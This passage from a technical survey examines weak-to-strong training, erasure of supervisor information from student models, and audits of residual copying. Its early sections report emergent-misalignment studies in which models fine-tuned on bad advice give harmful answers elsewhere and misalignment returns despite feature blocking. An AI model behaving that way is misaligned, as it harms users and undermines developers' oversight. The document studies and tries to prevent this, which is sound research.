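The best evidence for erasure comes from the schedule that fails in the two-coordinate example. In 2025, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which, as *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it, removes labeled concept directions from the model's activations during fine-tuning. They found that this changes how a model generalizes from the same training data. A blocked direction can't help the model fit its labels, so strengthening that direction wouldn't reduce the training loss. The model has to fit the labels another way, which may not involve the unwanted concept.

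Several follow-ups study emergent misalignment, in which a model that trains on bad advice in one field starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the directions responsible in Qwen2.5-14B before any such training. He gave the model identical answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and recorded how its activations differed. Then he removed those directions in different ways:

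- Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing random directions left 27.5%.
- Removing them only afterwards, while the model was answering, eliminated about a third of the misalignment.
- Preventing the weight updates from using them did nothing (26.6%, against 26.7% without the restriction).
- Editing them out of the trained weights left the misalignment in place. After one such edit, it took no stronger a push than before to bring the behavior back.

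The same directions had very different effects depending on when and where Nadaf removed them. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) found a similar contrast in a model that had learned to do what its training data warned against. Setting four internal features to zero while the model generated text left the rate of unwanted behavior at 88%, but fine-tuning with the same features set to zero reduced it to 0%. Both are single-author studies, and Nadaf's covers one model.

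How a direction is removed also matters. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) also reduced misalignment by projecting out a persona direction during training, in models of two other sizes. But when they instead pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from that direction, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to the push driving activations below their natural level, which gives the optimizer something to compensate for.

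These successes are less promising for a weakly supervised student than they look. In Nadaf's experiment, the model was meant to learn the bad advice in its own field without letting it spread. With the directions removed throughout, its score for giving that advice fell from 0.90 to 0.00, so it was no longer learning what it was trained on. He cautions that both results came from the same judge's alignment ratings, so the fall isn't independent evidence. In weak-to-strong training, the labels contain truth as well as errors, so an ablation that stopped the student from learning from them at all would be useless.

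Ustaomeroglu and Qu's *BLOCK-EM* (2026) is the most informative of these studies because it preserved the narrow task and then continued training for longer. They first identified 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B that could cause misalignment when strengthened and reduce it when weakened. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,900 examples of wrong financial advice, with a penalty of weight λ whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in a frozen copy of the original model. After one epoch, misalignment on unrelated questions was 40% without the penalty, 21% at λ = 1,000 and 2.8% at λ = 100,000, though at the highest setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Averaged over six fields, a moderate setting removed 93% of the misalignment and reduced performance on the narrow task by only 4%.

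With further epochs the misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. To test whether the later layers had learned to work around the block, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer above it, and misalignment still returned. They also replaced the layer-20 activations of the model in which it had returned with the original model's during generation, which eliminated the misalignment. The harmful signal was therefore already present at the blocked layer, in directions that the 20 features didn't cover. The same thing happens in the two-coordinate example, but here there are thousands of coordinates.

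A second search found new features at the same layer that could steer the model toward misalignment. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the training with both the old and new features blocked, misalignment stayed consistently lower. This was effectively one round of refitting, and it is the closest any of these studies comes to testing that schedule. The result supports blocking the information again in its new location, but it doesn't show how many more rounds the student would need.

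*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* proposes leaving the concept in the activations and modifying the weight gradients so that training can't strengthen the link between the concept and the label. This would suit a student that needs to detect double negatives to read them correctly. Nadaf's attempt to restrict weight updates had no effect, but he chose the directions differently and was trying to block a persona, not a link to a label.

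### What weak labels add

Erased information can return for two reasons. Traces of the old solution may survive in the weights, so that almost any further training revives it. The labels may also reward the student for having the information. When the student is retrained on unrelated data, only the surviving traces can bring it back. Training on weak labels adds a reward on every question the supervisor gets wrong, and that reward doesn't shrink as training continues.

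Surviving fine-tuning on unrelated data is therefore a rough minimum requirement for an eraser. If a concept returns when nothing in the data rewards learning it, the same eraser will probably fail when the labels do reward it. Passing this test doesn't show that an eraser would work for a student, because the student is trained on labels that reward the concept.

Retraining directly on the erased concept looks like the opposite extreme, because every example rewards it, whereas only 200 of the 1,000 weak labels in the running example reward copying over truth. Kodama and colleagues' runs on all clauses are a better match, since only some of those examples contained the erased clause. Diluting the reward barely slowed recovery, which took 9 epochs instead of 7 after gradient ascent and 10 in both cases after the task vector. Distillation was the exception, but it protects a student only if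 the developer has training data free of the supervisor's errors and the pretrained model it starts from can't already predict those errors.

Even direct relearning doesn't show the most that fine-tuning could recover. Most of these tests last a few hundred steps or use a few paragraphs of text, and *BLOCK-EM* held for one epoch before it began to fail. The supervisor's answers may also be harder to erase than facts about Harry Potter. A model has to store those facts somewhere, so erasure might destroy them, but a capable student can work out the supervisor's answer afresh from the question, using features it also needs to answer correctly.

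The concept-ablation results also differ from the weak-label case in that they concern behavior that the labels never directly rewarded and that is outside the training data, whereas the supervisor's errors are in the training data. In *BLOCK-EM*, the counterpart of a copied error is the wrong financial advice that the labels taught, and the model kept giving it, as intended. So the method's success at stopping misalignment from spreading isn't evidence that it would stop a student from copying its supervisor's errors.

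None of these studies trains a student on a weaker supervisor's labels. *BLOCK-EM* comes closest because its labels reward bad behavior throughout training, but those labels are all deliberately wrong, while a weak supervisor's labels are mostly right. A direct test would train the same student on the same weak labels for many epochs under each of the four schedules. After each epoch, it would measure how many of the supervisor's errors the student copies on held-out trusted questions. It would also need a run with random directions erased, as in Nadaf's experiment.

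## Weak-to-strong experiments: how much students copy errors

Students in weak-to-strong experiments copy some of their supervisors' errors, though fewer than their training rewards them for copying. Most direct measurements come from Burns and colleagues, who introduced the setup in 2023. They used models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family as students and supervisors. The tasks were 22 sets of yes/no language questions, chess puzzles, and preference data used in training ChatGPT.

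### Agreement with the supervisor

After ordinary fine-tuning, students often agreed with their supervisors on noticeably more test questions than the supervisors answered correctly. Two models with unrelated mistakes can't agree that often under the earlier agreement formula, so the students made the same errors as their supervisors more often than chance would explain.

Larger students repeated fewer of these errors, even though they have more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least with limited data.

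Part of the trend may arise because a small student would get many of the supervisor's missed questions wrong even after training on true labels. On a yes/no question, any wrong answer matches the supervisor's wrong answer, so these mistakes look like copied errors. If a student repeats 45% of its supervisor's errors, and a copy of the same model trained on true labels gets 30% of those questions wrong, the weak labels account for only 15 of the 45 percentage points.

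Students that agree less with their supervisors don't always recover more of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, larger students agreed less with their supervisors, but for a given supervisor they also recovered a smaller share of the gap (PGR).

### Copying increases during training

When a student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell, well before the end of its first pass through the training data. The student was probably getting better at predicting the supervisor. It couldn't have been memorizing individual labels, because it hadn't seen any question twice.

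To measure how much this hurt performance, Burns and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the true test labels was highest. This raised PGR by about 5 points on the preference data. On the language tasks, PGR was 15 points higher than at the end of training and 10 points higher than when they used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. They note that choosing the best stopping point from noisy measurements may slightly overstate these gains.

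They treat this kind of stopping as a diagnostic because it uses true labels that a developer wouldn't have. But a developer with a trusted set could use that set to choose when to stop. With 400 trusted questions, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 2 points, which is small enough to detect a large decline but too large to find the exact peak. An adversary that needs trusted labels should at least do better than choosing a stopping point with the same labels.

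### The confidence loss

The most successful remedy in the study needs no true labels. It rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor. Write f for the student's probability of yes, f_w for the supervisor's, and f̂ for the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

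where CE is the cross-entropy. The rounding threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as yes. The weight α climbs from zero during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

This is equivalent to training the student toward a blend of the two answers, (1 − α)f_w + αf̂. Suppose the true answer is yes and the supervisor is certain that it is no. Ordinary training pulls the student's probability of yes toward 0. With α at 0.75 and a rounding threshold of 0.5, the loss instead strengthens whichever answer the student already leans toward. If the student starts at 0.7, the target is 0.75, so it becomes slightly more confident in the right answer. If it starts at 0.3, the target is 0, so training teaches it the supervisor's error.

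With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For small students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The loss also made students agree less with their supervisors, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' errors. In a few cases, a student agreed with the true labels more often than with its supervisor. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added about 15 points of PGR with ordinary fine-tuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

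The loss reduces the advantage of copying the supervisor's errors, but a student that copies them can still achieve a lower loss than a truthful one. In the running example, a truthful student that can't predict the errors can get its loss no lower than 0.50 under ordinary training and 0.20 with α at 0.75, while a copying student can reach zero in both cases. The method therefore relies on students starting out closer to the truth than to the supervisor.

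In related theoretical work, Xu and colleagues' analysis of cross-entropy suggests that a student is more likely to outperform its supervisor when its predictions are more concentrated on one answer. In their experiments, adding a reverse cross-entropy term consistently improved students.

### Regularizers that didn't help

Burns and colleagues tried many other ways to keep students from fitting the weak labels too closely. Stronger weight decay, dropout, low-rank weight updates and averaging the weights over training did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning. Neither did fitting a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole model, or using a loss designed for noisy labels.

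The OpenAI team had students rephrase each question and penalized them for answering the two versions differently, but accuracy didn't improve on the datasets they tried. Lang and colleagues' theorem suggests that a student should correct errors if it treats paraphrases alike. The result doesn't refute the theorem, which also requires that mislabeled questions have enough correctly labeled neighbors.

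The other failed attempt was to add random noise to the weak labels. Students then predicted the supervisor less well, especially early in training, but didn't end up more accurate. An adversary could likewise remove some information about the supervisor from the student without making it more accurate.

Filtering the training data to the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident improved students when the labels were about 60% accurate, but it stopped helping when label accuracy reached around 70% to 80%.

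The experiments were preliminary, and the team didn't fully tune each method. They add that their students were already poor at imitating supervisors, so regularization might matter more for students that can fit the labels well. They cite adversarial training as a remedy for known biases but don't report testing it.

### Errors that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues varied how easily a student could imitate its supervisor by building artificial supervisors for SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor was a linear probe trained on only the first k features of a language model's representation of each question. The student was a linear probe trained on more of the features, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly.

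| Supervisor's errors | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| A probe on fewer features than the student has | Little improvement on the supervisor; agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy |
| Random flips of the true labels, at the same error rate | Much more accurate than its labels |
| A probe on 300 features, plus random flips | About as accurate as the 300-feature probe without the flips |

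In the last case, the student averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. More data would not have removed the systematic errors, because the 300-feature probe repeats them on every new batch of questions.

Recent theory explains this pattern for linear students. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a student inherits the parts of a supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but students trained on them have errors of 3 and 6. Most of the first group's error lies outside what the student can represent, while most of the second group's lies inside it. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) likewise finds that a student inherits its teacher's error one-to-one within the directions it has learned and suppresses it elsewhere. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong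 Generalization* (2026) describes the condition for this filtering as a limit on a resource that the two training stages share, tight enough to keep out the teacher's error but loose enough to let the student learn the target.

These results give some theoretical support to erasure. If an eraser could delete a direction that carried the supervisor's errors but not the truth, the student would copy fewer of those errors. The student's own limits already have this effect, but they loosen as students become more capable. *Accuracy Is Not Value* also shows why a developer can't tell whether a student outperforms its supervisor without true answers. It constructs two worlds with identical questions and supervisor answers, where a student outperforms the supervisor in one world and does worse in the other.

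The strongest test in the 2023 study made imitation trivial. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's judgment and asked the student what it thought. The average PGR across tasks fell almost to zero:

| Training method | Original prompts | Supervisor's judgment in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

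The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average gain was 0.046 with an uncertainty of 0.108, so the overall gain could be zero.

This experiment quantifies the earlier warning that future models may imitate people far more easily than these students imitated small models. A human supervisor's answer usually won't be in the prompt, but a future model may be able to predict it almost as well as if it were. The difference in how easily models imitate people and small models may have shrunk since 2023, because newer models were probably trained on much more text written by other language models.

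### Retraining the last layer on trusted answers

Weak labels may damage a student's answers more than its representation. Linear probes that Burns and colleagues trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%, so fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the gap between the original probe and full fine-tuning.

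Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had made the truth easier to read from the student's activations. This suggests fine-tuning a student on weak labels, then replacing its last layer with one trained on trusted answers.

The same method works on image classifiers that have learned a shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where most birds appeared on their usual background. They measured accuracy on the group of pictures the network classified worst, then repeated the test with the backgrounds replaced by plain gray.

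| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy | Same, with gray backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network in the last row, which was trained without any birds on the wrong background, had learned to recognize birds almost perfectly, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko's team therefore keep the earlier layers and retrain only the last one, using a small held-out set in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. They report that this matches or beats far more complicated methods.

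For a student, the four groups would be the combinations of true answer and supervisor's answer. In a trusted set with equal numbers of each, the supervisor is right half the time, so copying its answers would give the new layer only chance accuracy. The method uses the same information as a conditional adversary or task-conditional LEACE, but requires only a single logistic regression. A penalty that needs trusted labels is worth the added complexity only if it beats this baseline with the same number of labels.

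Weak supervision is harder than the bird pictures, whose labels were all correct. In the last row of the table, bird and background predict the training label equally well. For a weakly supervised student, the supervisor's answer always predicts the label, but the truth predicts it only 80% of the time in the running example. The 78% result is some evidence that the truth still survives.

The harder feature may not always remain in the network's representation. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested images that paired an easy digit with a harder picture, and the harder feature was usually still readable. The exception was when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the picture showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to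 Spurious Correlations?* It could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the classifier remained susceptible to shortcuts. A penalty that reshapes the lower layers would have its best chance of beating the baseline in cases like these.

### A replication with open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B as the student and Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model with a sixteenth as many parameters, as the supervisor. Four of its 25 datasets were so easy that every model scored almost perfectly. On the other 21, students always outperformed their supervisors. The team then tried to improve on this result, mostly without success:

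- The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another).
- Penalizing uncertain predictions, or training only on questions where the student was unsure, was not convincingly better than cross-entropy.
- Relabeling the training data with the student's own answers and training a fresh copy on them, twice in a row, brought no consistent improvement.
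- Probes trained on the student's middle-layer activations and the weak labels did poorly on many datasets, whether they answered the questions directly, relabeled the data, or picked out suspicious labels to drop.

The confidence loss had little effect here, as it did in the original study at roughly these model sizes. The probes' failure is more informative for erasure. These probes were trained only on weak labels, while the 78% probe was trained on true ones, so the difference may come from the labels rather than from what the activations contain.

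EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, there was little copying left to remove, and the failures are weak evidence about tasks where students copy more. The team adds that developers need a source of truth better than ordinary human supervision to check that a student has generalized as intended, because results vary so much between datasets.

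### Supervisors that have learned a shortcut

On most benchmarks, nobody knows what causes the supervisor's errors. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, used image datasets where the likely cause is known, including the bird pictures. They paired pretrained vision models, froze them, and trained only the final classification layers. They varied the share of minority pictures, such as waterbirds on land, separately in the supervisor's training data and in the pictures the supervisor labeled for the student.

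Giving the student more minority pictures helped when the supervisor had trained on balanced data, but if the supervisor had learned the shortcut, the student's gain over it shrank as the student's data became more balanced. This is probably because such a supervisor often mislabels minority pictures, so adding more of them gives the student more examples of the same error. In the paper's theory, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the minority shares in the supervisor's and the student's data. Developers who collect more of the questions a supervisor finds hard may therefore see this backfire if the same supervisor labels them.

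Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no true answers or knowledge of the shortcut. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less severely. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of models and data. Selecting the examples added 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and the milder loss added 0.5 to 3.5.

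When the supervisor had learned the shortcut, the selected examples included fewer minority pictures, and so probably fewer of the supervisor's systematic errors. The same milder loss did not help on language tasks in the 2023 study, where the errors had no single dominant cause. The remedy may therefore work best on the kind of error this study was designed to include.

### Copying in written answers

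Nearly all of these experiments use questions with a few fixed answers, and written solutions may give students more to copy. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on weaker models' solutions to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, and it learned no mathematical reasoning from them.

They also tested label refinement, in which the student sees some of the weak answers as examples and then writes new answers to train on. Refinement still did worse than training on a capable model's solutions. Under their theoretical assumptions, weak training and refinement both leave an error that no amount of data removes. A third procedure avoids this error by statistically inferring how the pretrained model's data and the weak labels each differ from the target, but they describe it as idealized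 and possibly impractical.

### Erasure and adversaries on a real student

No published experiment appears to have applied gradient reversal, INLP or LEACE to a weak-to-strong student. EleutherAI released LEACE and ran weak-to-strong experiments, but didn't combine the two.

The nearest result, from *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), is about how fast networks learn. The paper concludes that LEACE reliably makes features less prominent and harder to learn. Quadratic erasers, which also target information in the variances and covariances, were less reliable, and every version the researchers tried backfired in some way.

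Slowing a student down could be useful, because students in the 2023 study seemed to learn the truth first and the supervisor's errors later. If LEACE delayed only the learning of errors, a student could learn more of the truth before training had to stop. The developer would still need to know when to stop, and would need to find an erasure target that doesn't also slow the learning of the truth.

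The prompts that contain the supervisor's judgment would make a good first test, because the judgment is known for every question and a student can answer truthfully without it. Deleting the sentence that states the judgment would bring PGR back up from 0.002 to about 0.2, so an eraser or adversary that raised PGR as much with the sentence left in would have removed the cue's influence. The bird pictures would allow a similar test, because the background is known for every image and the frozen representations are ready for LEACE. On the ordinary language tasks, the confidence loss already recovers nearly 80% of the gap for the largest students, so a penalty could add at most about 20 points.

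## Audits: how much supervisor information a student retains

A developer who has tried to remove supervisor information from a student needs to check how much is left. The audits below are ordered from weakest to strongest. S again stands for the supervisor's answer.

| Audit | What a bad result shows | What a clean result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The training adversary's own score | The adversary can still read S | Anything a newly trained probe would find |
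| New linear probe | A weighted sum of activations predicts S | S in a nonlinear form |
| New nonlinear probe | The student's activations predict S in some form | Information about S that the truth doesn't explain |
| Probe among questions with the same true answer | The activations contain information about S beyond the truth | Information that only a stronger probe could read |
| Intervention on the activations | The student's answers depend on the information | A second copy that the intervention didn't touch |
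| Relearning test | The student returns to copying unusually fast | Copying that returns only after longer training |

The adversary's own score is the weakest evidence of removal, since Elazar and Goldberg's newly trained probe recovered information that their adversary had missed. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the adversary has to keep training after the representation is frozen, and that its failure to recover the information is evidence of removal only at that stage.

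LEACE guarantees that a linear probe will find no supervisor information in the data used to fit the eraser, so testing the probe on that data is uninformative. Fitting the eraser, training the probe and running the final test each require a separate set of questions.

### Conditional AUROC and the imputation ceiling

An attacker's AUROC is computed over pairs of questions, one that the supervisor answered yes and one that it answered no. The running example has 500 × 500 = 250,000 such pairs, but the two questions have the same true answer in only 80,000 of them (32%). In the other 68%, an attacker can do well using only the true answers, without any information about the supervisor.

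*Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls the best AUROC that anyone can get from the true answers alone the imputation ceiling:

$$\text{ceiling} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12|\beta|$$

Here β is the association between truth and supervisor from Proposition 1. In the running example, the ceiling is 0.80, as given earlier. A score below the ceiling doesn't show that a student is clean.

The conditional AUROC avoids this ambiguity by using only pairs with the same true answer:

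$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{cond}} = v_{\text{yes}}\,\text{AUROC}(S \mid Y=\text{yes}) + v_{\text{no}}\,\text{AUROC}(S \mid Y=\text{no})$$

The weights v are each class's share of those pairs, one half each in the running example. If the activations contain no information about S beyond what the truth provides, the result is 0.5 for every attacker.

The attacker's average score can hide a difference between the classes. If the student copies only the false yeses, an attacker who sees its answers scores 0.5 on questions whose correct answer is yes and 1.0 on those whose correct answer is no, for an average of 0.75. A developer should report the score for each class as well as the average.

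### Face attributes: a clean linear audit and a failed nonlinear one

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* first tested these measures on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of faces labeled with 40 yes/no attributes. In each test, one attribute was the task (for a student, the truth) and another was the information to erase (for a student, the supervisor's answer). The researchers chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, and 85 had enough images of all four yes/no combinations. They used four frozen image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) and split the photographs by person, so that nobody appeared in more than one of the sets used for fitting the eraser, training the attackers and testing.

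After LEACE, the results depended on the audit:

| Audit after LEACE | AUROC, range over the four encoders |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the eraser's own data | 0.500 |
| Linear probe on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural-network probe on new people | 0.863–0.903 |
| Conditional AUROC, better of the two attackers | 0.860–0.900 |

LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage in place, measured as how far the conditional AUROC was above 0.5. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) did barely better, with a conditional AUROC 0.004 to 0.009 lower.

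TC-LEACE's advantage should be less damage to the task. It reduced the part of the linear probe's AUROC loss that comes from comparing images with different values of the erased attribute, from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007. This improvement did not pass the study's preregistered test after correction for multiple testing. Nearly all of it came from the third of pairs with the strongest association, where TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of this loss.

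Most of these pairs are a poor match for a useful supervisor. In the middle third, |β| averaged 0.063, which corresponds to a supervisor with 53% accuracy on balanced questions. The average in the top third corresponds to only 61% accuracy.

### Chest radiographs: a population-level audit that passed

The second dataset is much closer to weak supervision. CANDID-PTX contains 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the information to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A tube appeared in 1,253 of the 3,196 images with a pneumothorax, but in only 170 of the images without one.

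If we treat the diagnosis as the true label and the tube as the supervisor's answer, the supervisor is right 89% of the time. It misses 61% of the positive cases and wrongly flags 1% of the negative ones. The association β is 0.77, so the imputation ceiling is 0.886.

The table gives AUROCs for the study's main encoder, RAD-DINO, which its developers trained on chest radiographs.

| Measure | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
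|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the activations alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Diagnosis, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural-network probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The second row shows that an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis after the LEACE edit. A developer who looked only at the first row would miss this and approve the edit, because 0.804 is below the ceiling. The first row also makes TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE because TC-LEACE keeps the diagnosis, but the two leak similar amounts of information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis reveals.

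LEACE hurt the linear probe mainly on the cases that the "supervisor" got right. The probability that the probe ranked a collapsed lung with a tube above a healthy lung without one fell from 0.95 to 0.61. For collapsed lungs without a tube, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. A student with a linear last layer could lose accuracy in the same way, on the positive cases that its supervisor labeled correctly. TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the linear probe's total drop in performance.

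Neither eraser stopped the neural-network attacker, and a student's upper layers are also nonlinear. Part of the remaining leakage came from too little data. TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 images of a tube without a pneumothorax. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the images they later attacked, the linear attacker's AUROC after TC-LEACE was 0.50 among healthy lungs and 0.48 among collapsed ones. After LEACE it was still 0.56 and 0.53, so more data would not have fixed LEACE. The neural network's conditional AUROC was 0.655 after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE. For a student, the rare images of a tube without a pneumothorax correspond to false yeses in the trusted set, and a developer with only a few false yeses can expect a similar gap in protection.

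The study also tested the residual method, which increased the leakage. The neural network's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with another medical encoder. The residuals in the running example revealed the supervisor's errors for the same reason.

These results come from one pair of labels at one hospital, and the researchers had explored the data before settling on their hypotheses. Two other encoders showed the same pattern. The main difference from the student case is that a chest tube is visible in the image, whereas a student has to work out its supervisor's answer from the question.

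### Controls for what a probe learns by itself

A probe can score well by memorizing its training data or by using a feature that is merely correlated with S. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task to check for this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the procedure: train the same kind of probe on random labels, then subtract its accuracy from the real probe's to get the selectivity.

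The control's random labels should be assigned to features that recur in both the training and test data. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabels the training and test texts to match, so a probe can succeed on the control only by recognizing individual words. If every question is different and has its own random label, no probe can do better than guessing on new questions, and the control reveals little about memorization. An equivalent control for the student would assign a random label to each topic or question template.

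*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) refines the method to control for position. Its probes predicted whether a state from a model's chain of reasoning would lead to the right answer when inserted elsewhere. Position was a confounder because earlier states succeeded more often, so one control shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

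With a student, the true answer takes the place of position, so the developer should shuffle the supervisor's answers only among questions with the same true answer. Shuffling them across all questions would also break the link between S and the true answer, and a probe that detects only the true answer would then appear to detect the supervisor's answers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used the within-class shuffle to measure noise, and attackers trained on the shuffled labels rarely exceeded a conditional AUROC of 0.523 on the faces or 0.578 on the radiographs. A developer who got 0.55 on data like the radiographs could not distinguish that result from chance.

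Selectivity, the real probe's score minus the control's, can mislead when the control is unusually easy or hard. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was negative for two grammatical properties because memorizing a random label for each word was easier than reading the real property. For other properties, the control did worse than a constant guess, which made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. Developers should report both scores, not just the difference.

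Unlike accuracy, description length measures how much effort a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020) applied it to probing, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) sets out two ways to compute it. In one of them, prequential coding, the probe predicts each label in turn from what it has learned so far, then trains on that label. The description length is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the correct labels.

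Suppose probes for S on two students both end up perfect on the running example, but the first learns the rule after 100 questions and the second after 800. Until then, each probe predicts S from the true answer alone, which takes 0.72 bits per question. The total is 72 bits for the first probe and 578 for the second, compared with 722 for a probe that never learns the rule. An accuracy test at the end would give both probes the same score, although S is much easier to extract from the first student's activations.

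### Testing use and relearning

A high conditional AUROC doesn't prove that a student copies its supervisor, because the truthful student in the double-negative example would have one too. Removing a candidate direction and counting the answers that become correct, as described in the section on probing studies, tests for copying more directly.

If no answers change, the student may have been using another copy of the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its subtitle that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". The developer should therefore train a new probe after the intervention, using questions with the same true answer. If the new probe can still predict S, the intervention was incomplete and the unchanged answers are uninformative.

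Relearning tests can find information that probes miss. The developer fine-tunes the audited student on a small batch of weak labels and counts the steps until it repeats, say, half of the supervisor's errors on held-out trusted questions. A capable student may learn the errors quickly even if it retained nothing, so the developer runs the same test on a copy of the same pretrained model that was trained only on true answers. If the audited student relearns the errors much faster than this copy, it has probably retained information from its supervisor.

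### Counting copied errors

The behavioral audit uses the student's answers and not its internals. On a set of trusted questions, the developer compares the student's error rate where the supervisor is wrong with its error rate where the supervisor is right. Burns and colleagues split their agreement figures by whether the supervisor was right.

Suppose a supervisor gets 200 questions wrong and 800 right, and its student errs on 100 of the questions the supervisor got wrong and 80 of those it got right. The student's error rates are 50% and 10%, a gap of 40 points. If the student's errors were unrelated to the supervisor's, the two rates would differ only by chance.

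*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) models one classifier as copying another's response with probability p and otherwise answering independently. If the student's error rate when answering independently is e, it is wrong on a share p + (1 − p)e of the questions the supervisor gets wrong and (1 − p)e of those the supervisor gets right. The gap between these shares is p, so this student behaves as if it copied the supervisor 40% of the time.

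Researchers more often report error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced for comparing image classifiers with people. It is the share of questions that the student and supervisor both get right or both get wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were independent, divided by the largest possible difference. For this student it is (0.82 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or 0.42. Klein and colleagues prove that error consistency equals the copying probability when the student and supervisor are equally accurate, but that unequal accuracies distort it. It is always zero if either makes no mistakes. To remove the distortion, they recommend a test set on which the reference, here the supervisor, is right half the time.

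Sampling error limits what this audit can detect. With 1,000 audited questions and a supervisor who is right 80% of the time, there are only 200 known errors. At an error rate of 50%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 43% to 57%. If a penalty reduced copying from 50% to 45% of the supervisor's errors, an audit of this size could easily miss it. Testing both students on the same questions helps, because their results are then usually correlated.

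| Supervisor's accuracy | Questions audited | Known errors | Standard error at a rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 95% | 1,000 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 80% | 12,500 | 2,500 | 1.0 point |

The first row has about 100 false yeses and about 100 false noes, so auditing them separately gives a standard error of 5 points for each.

### When both fail on the same hard questions

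Two models can make the same mistakes without either having learned from the other. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard. The supervisor is right on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones. The student is right on 99% and 75%, and within each half its errors are unrelated to the supervisor's.

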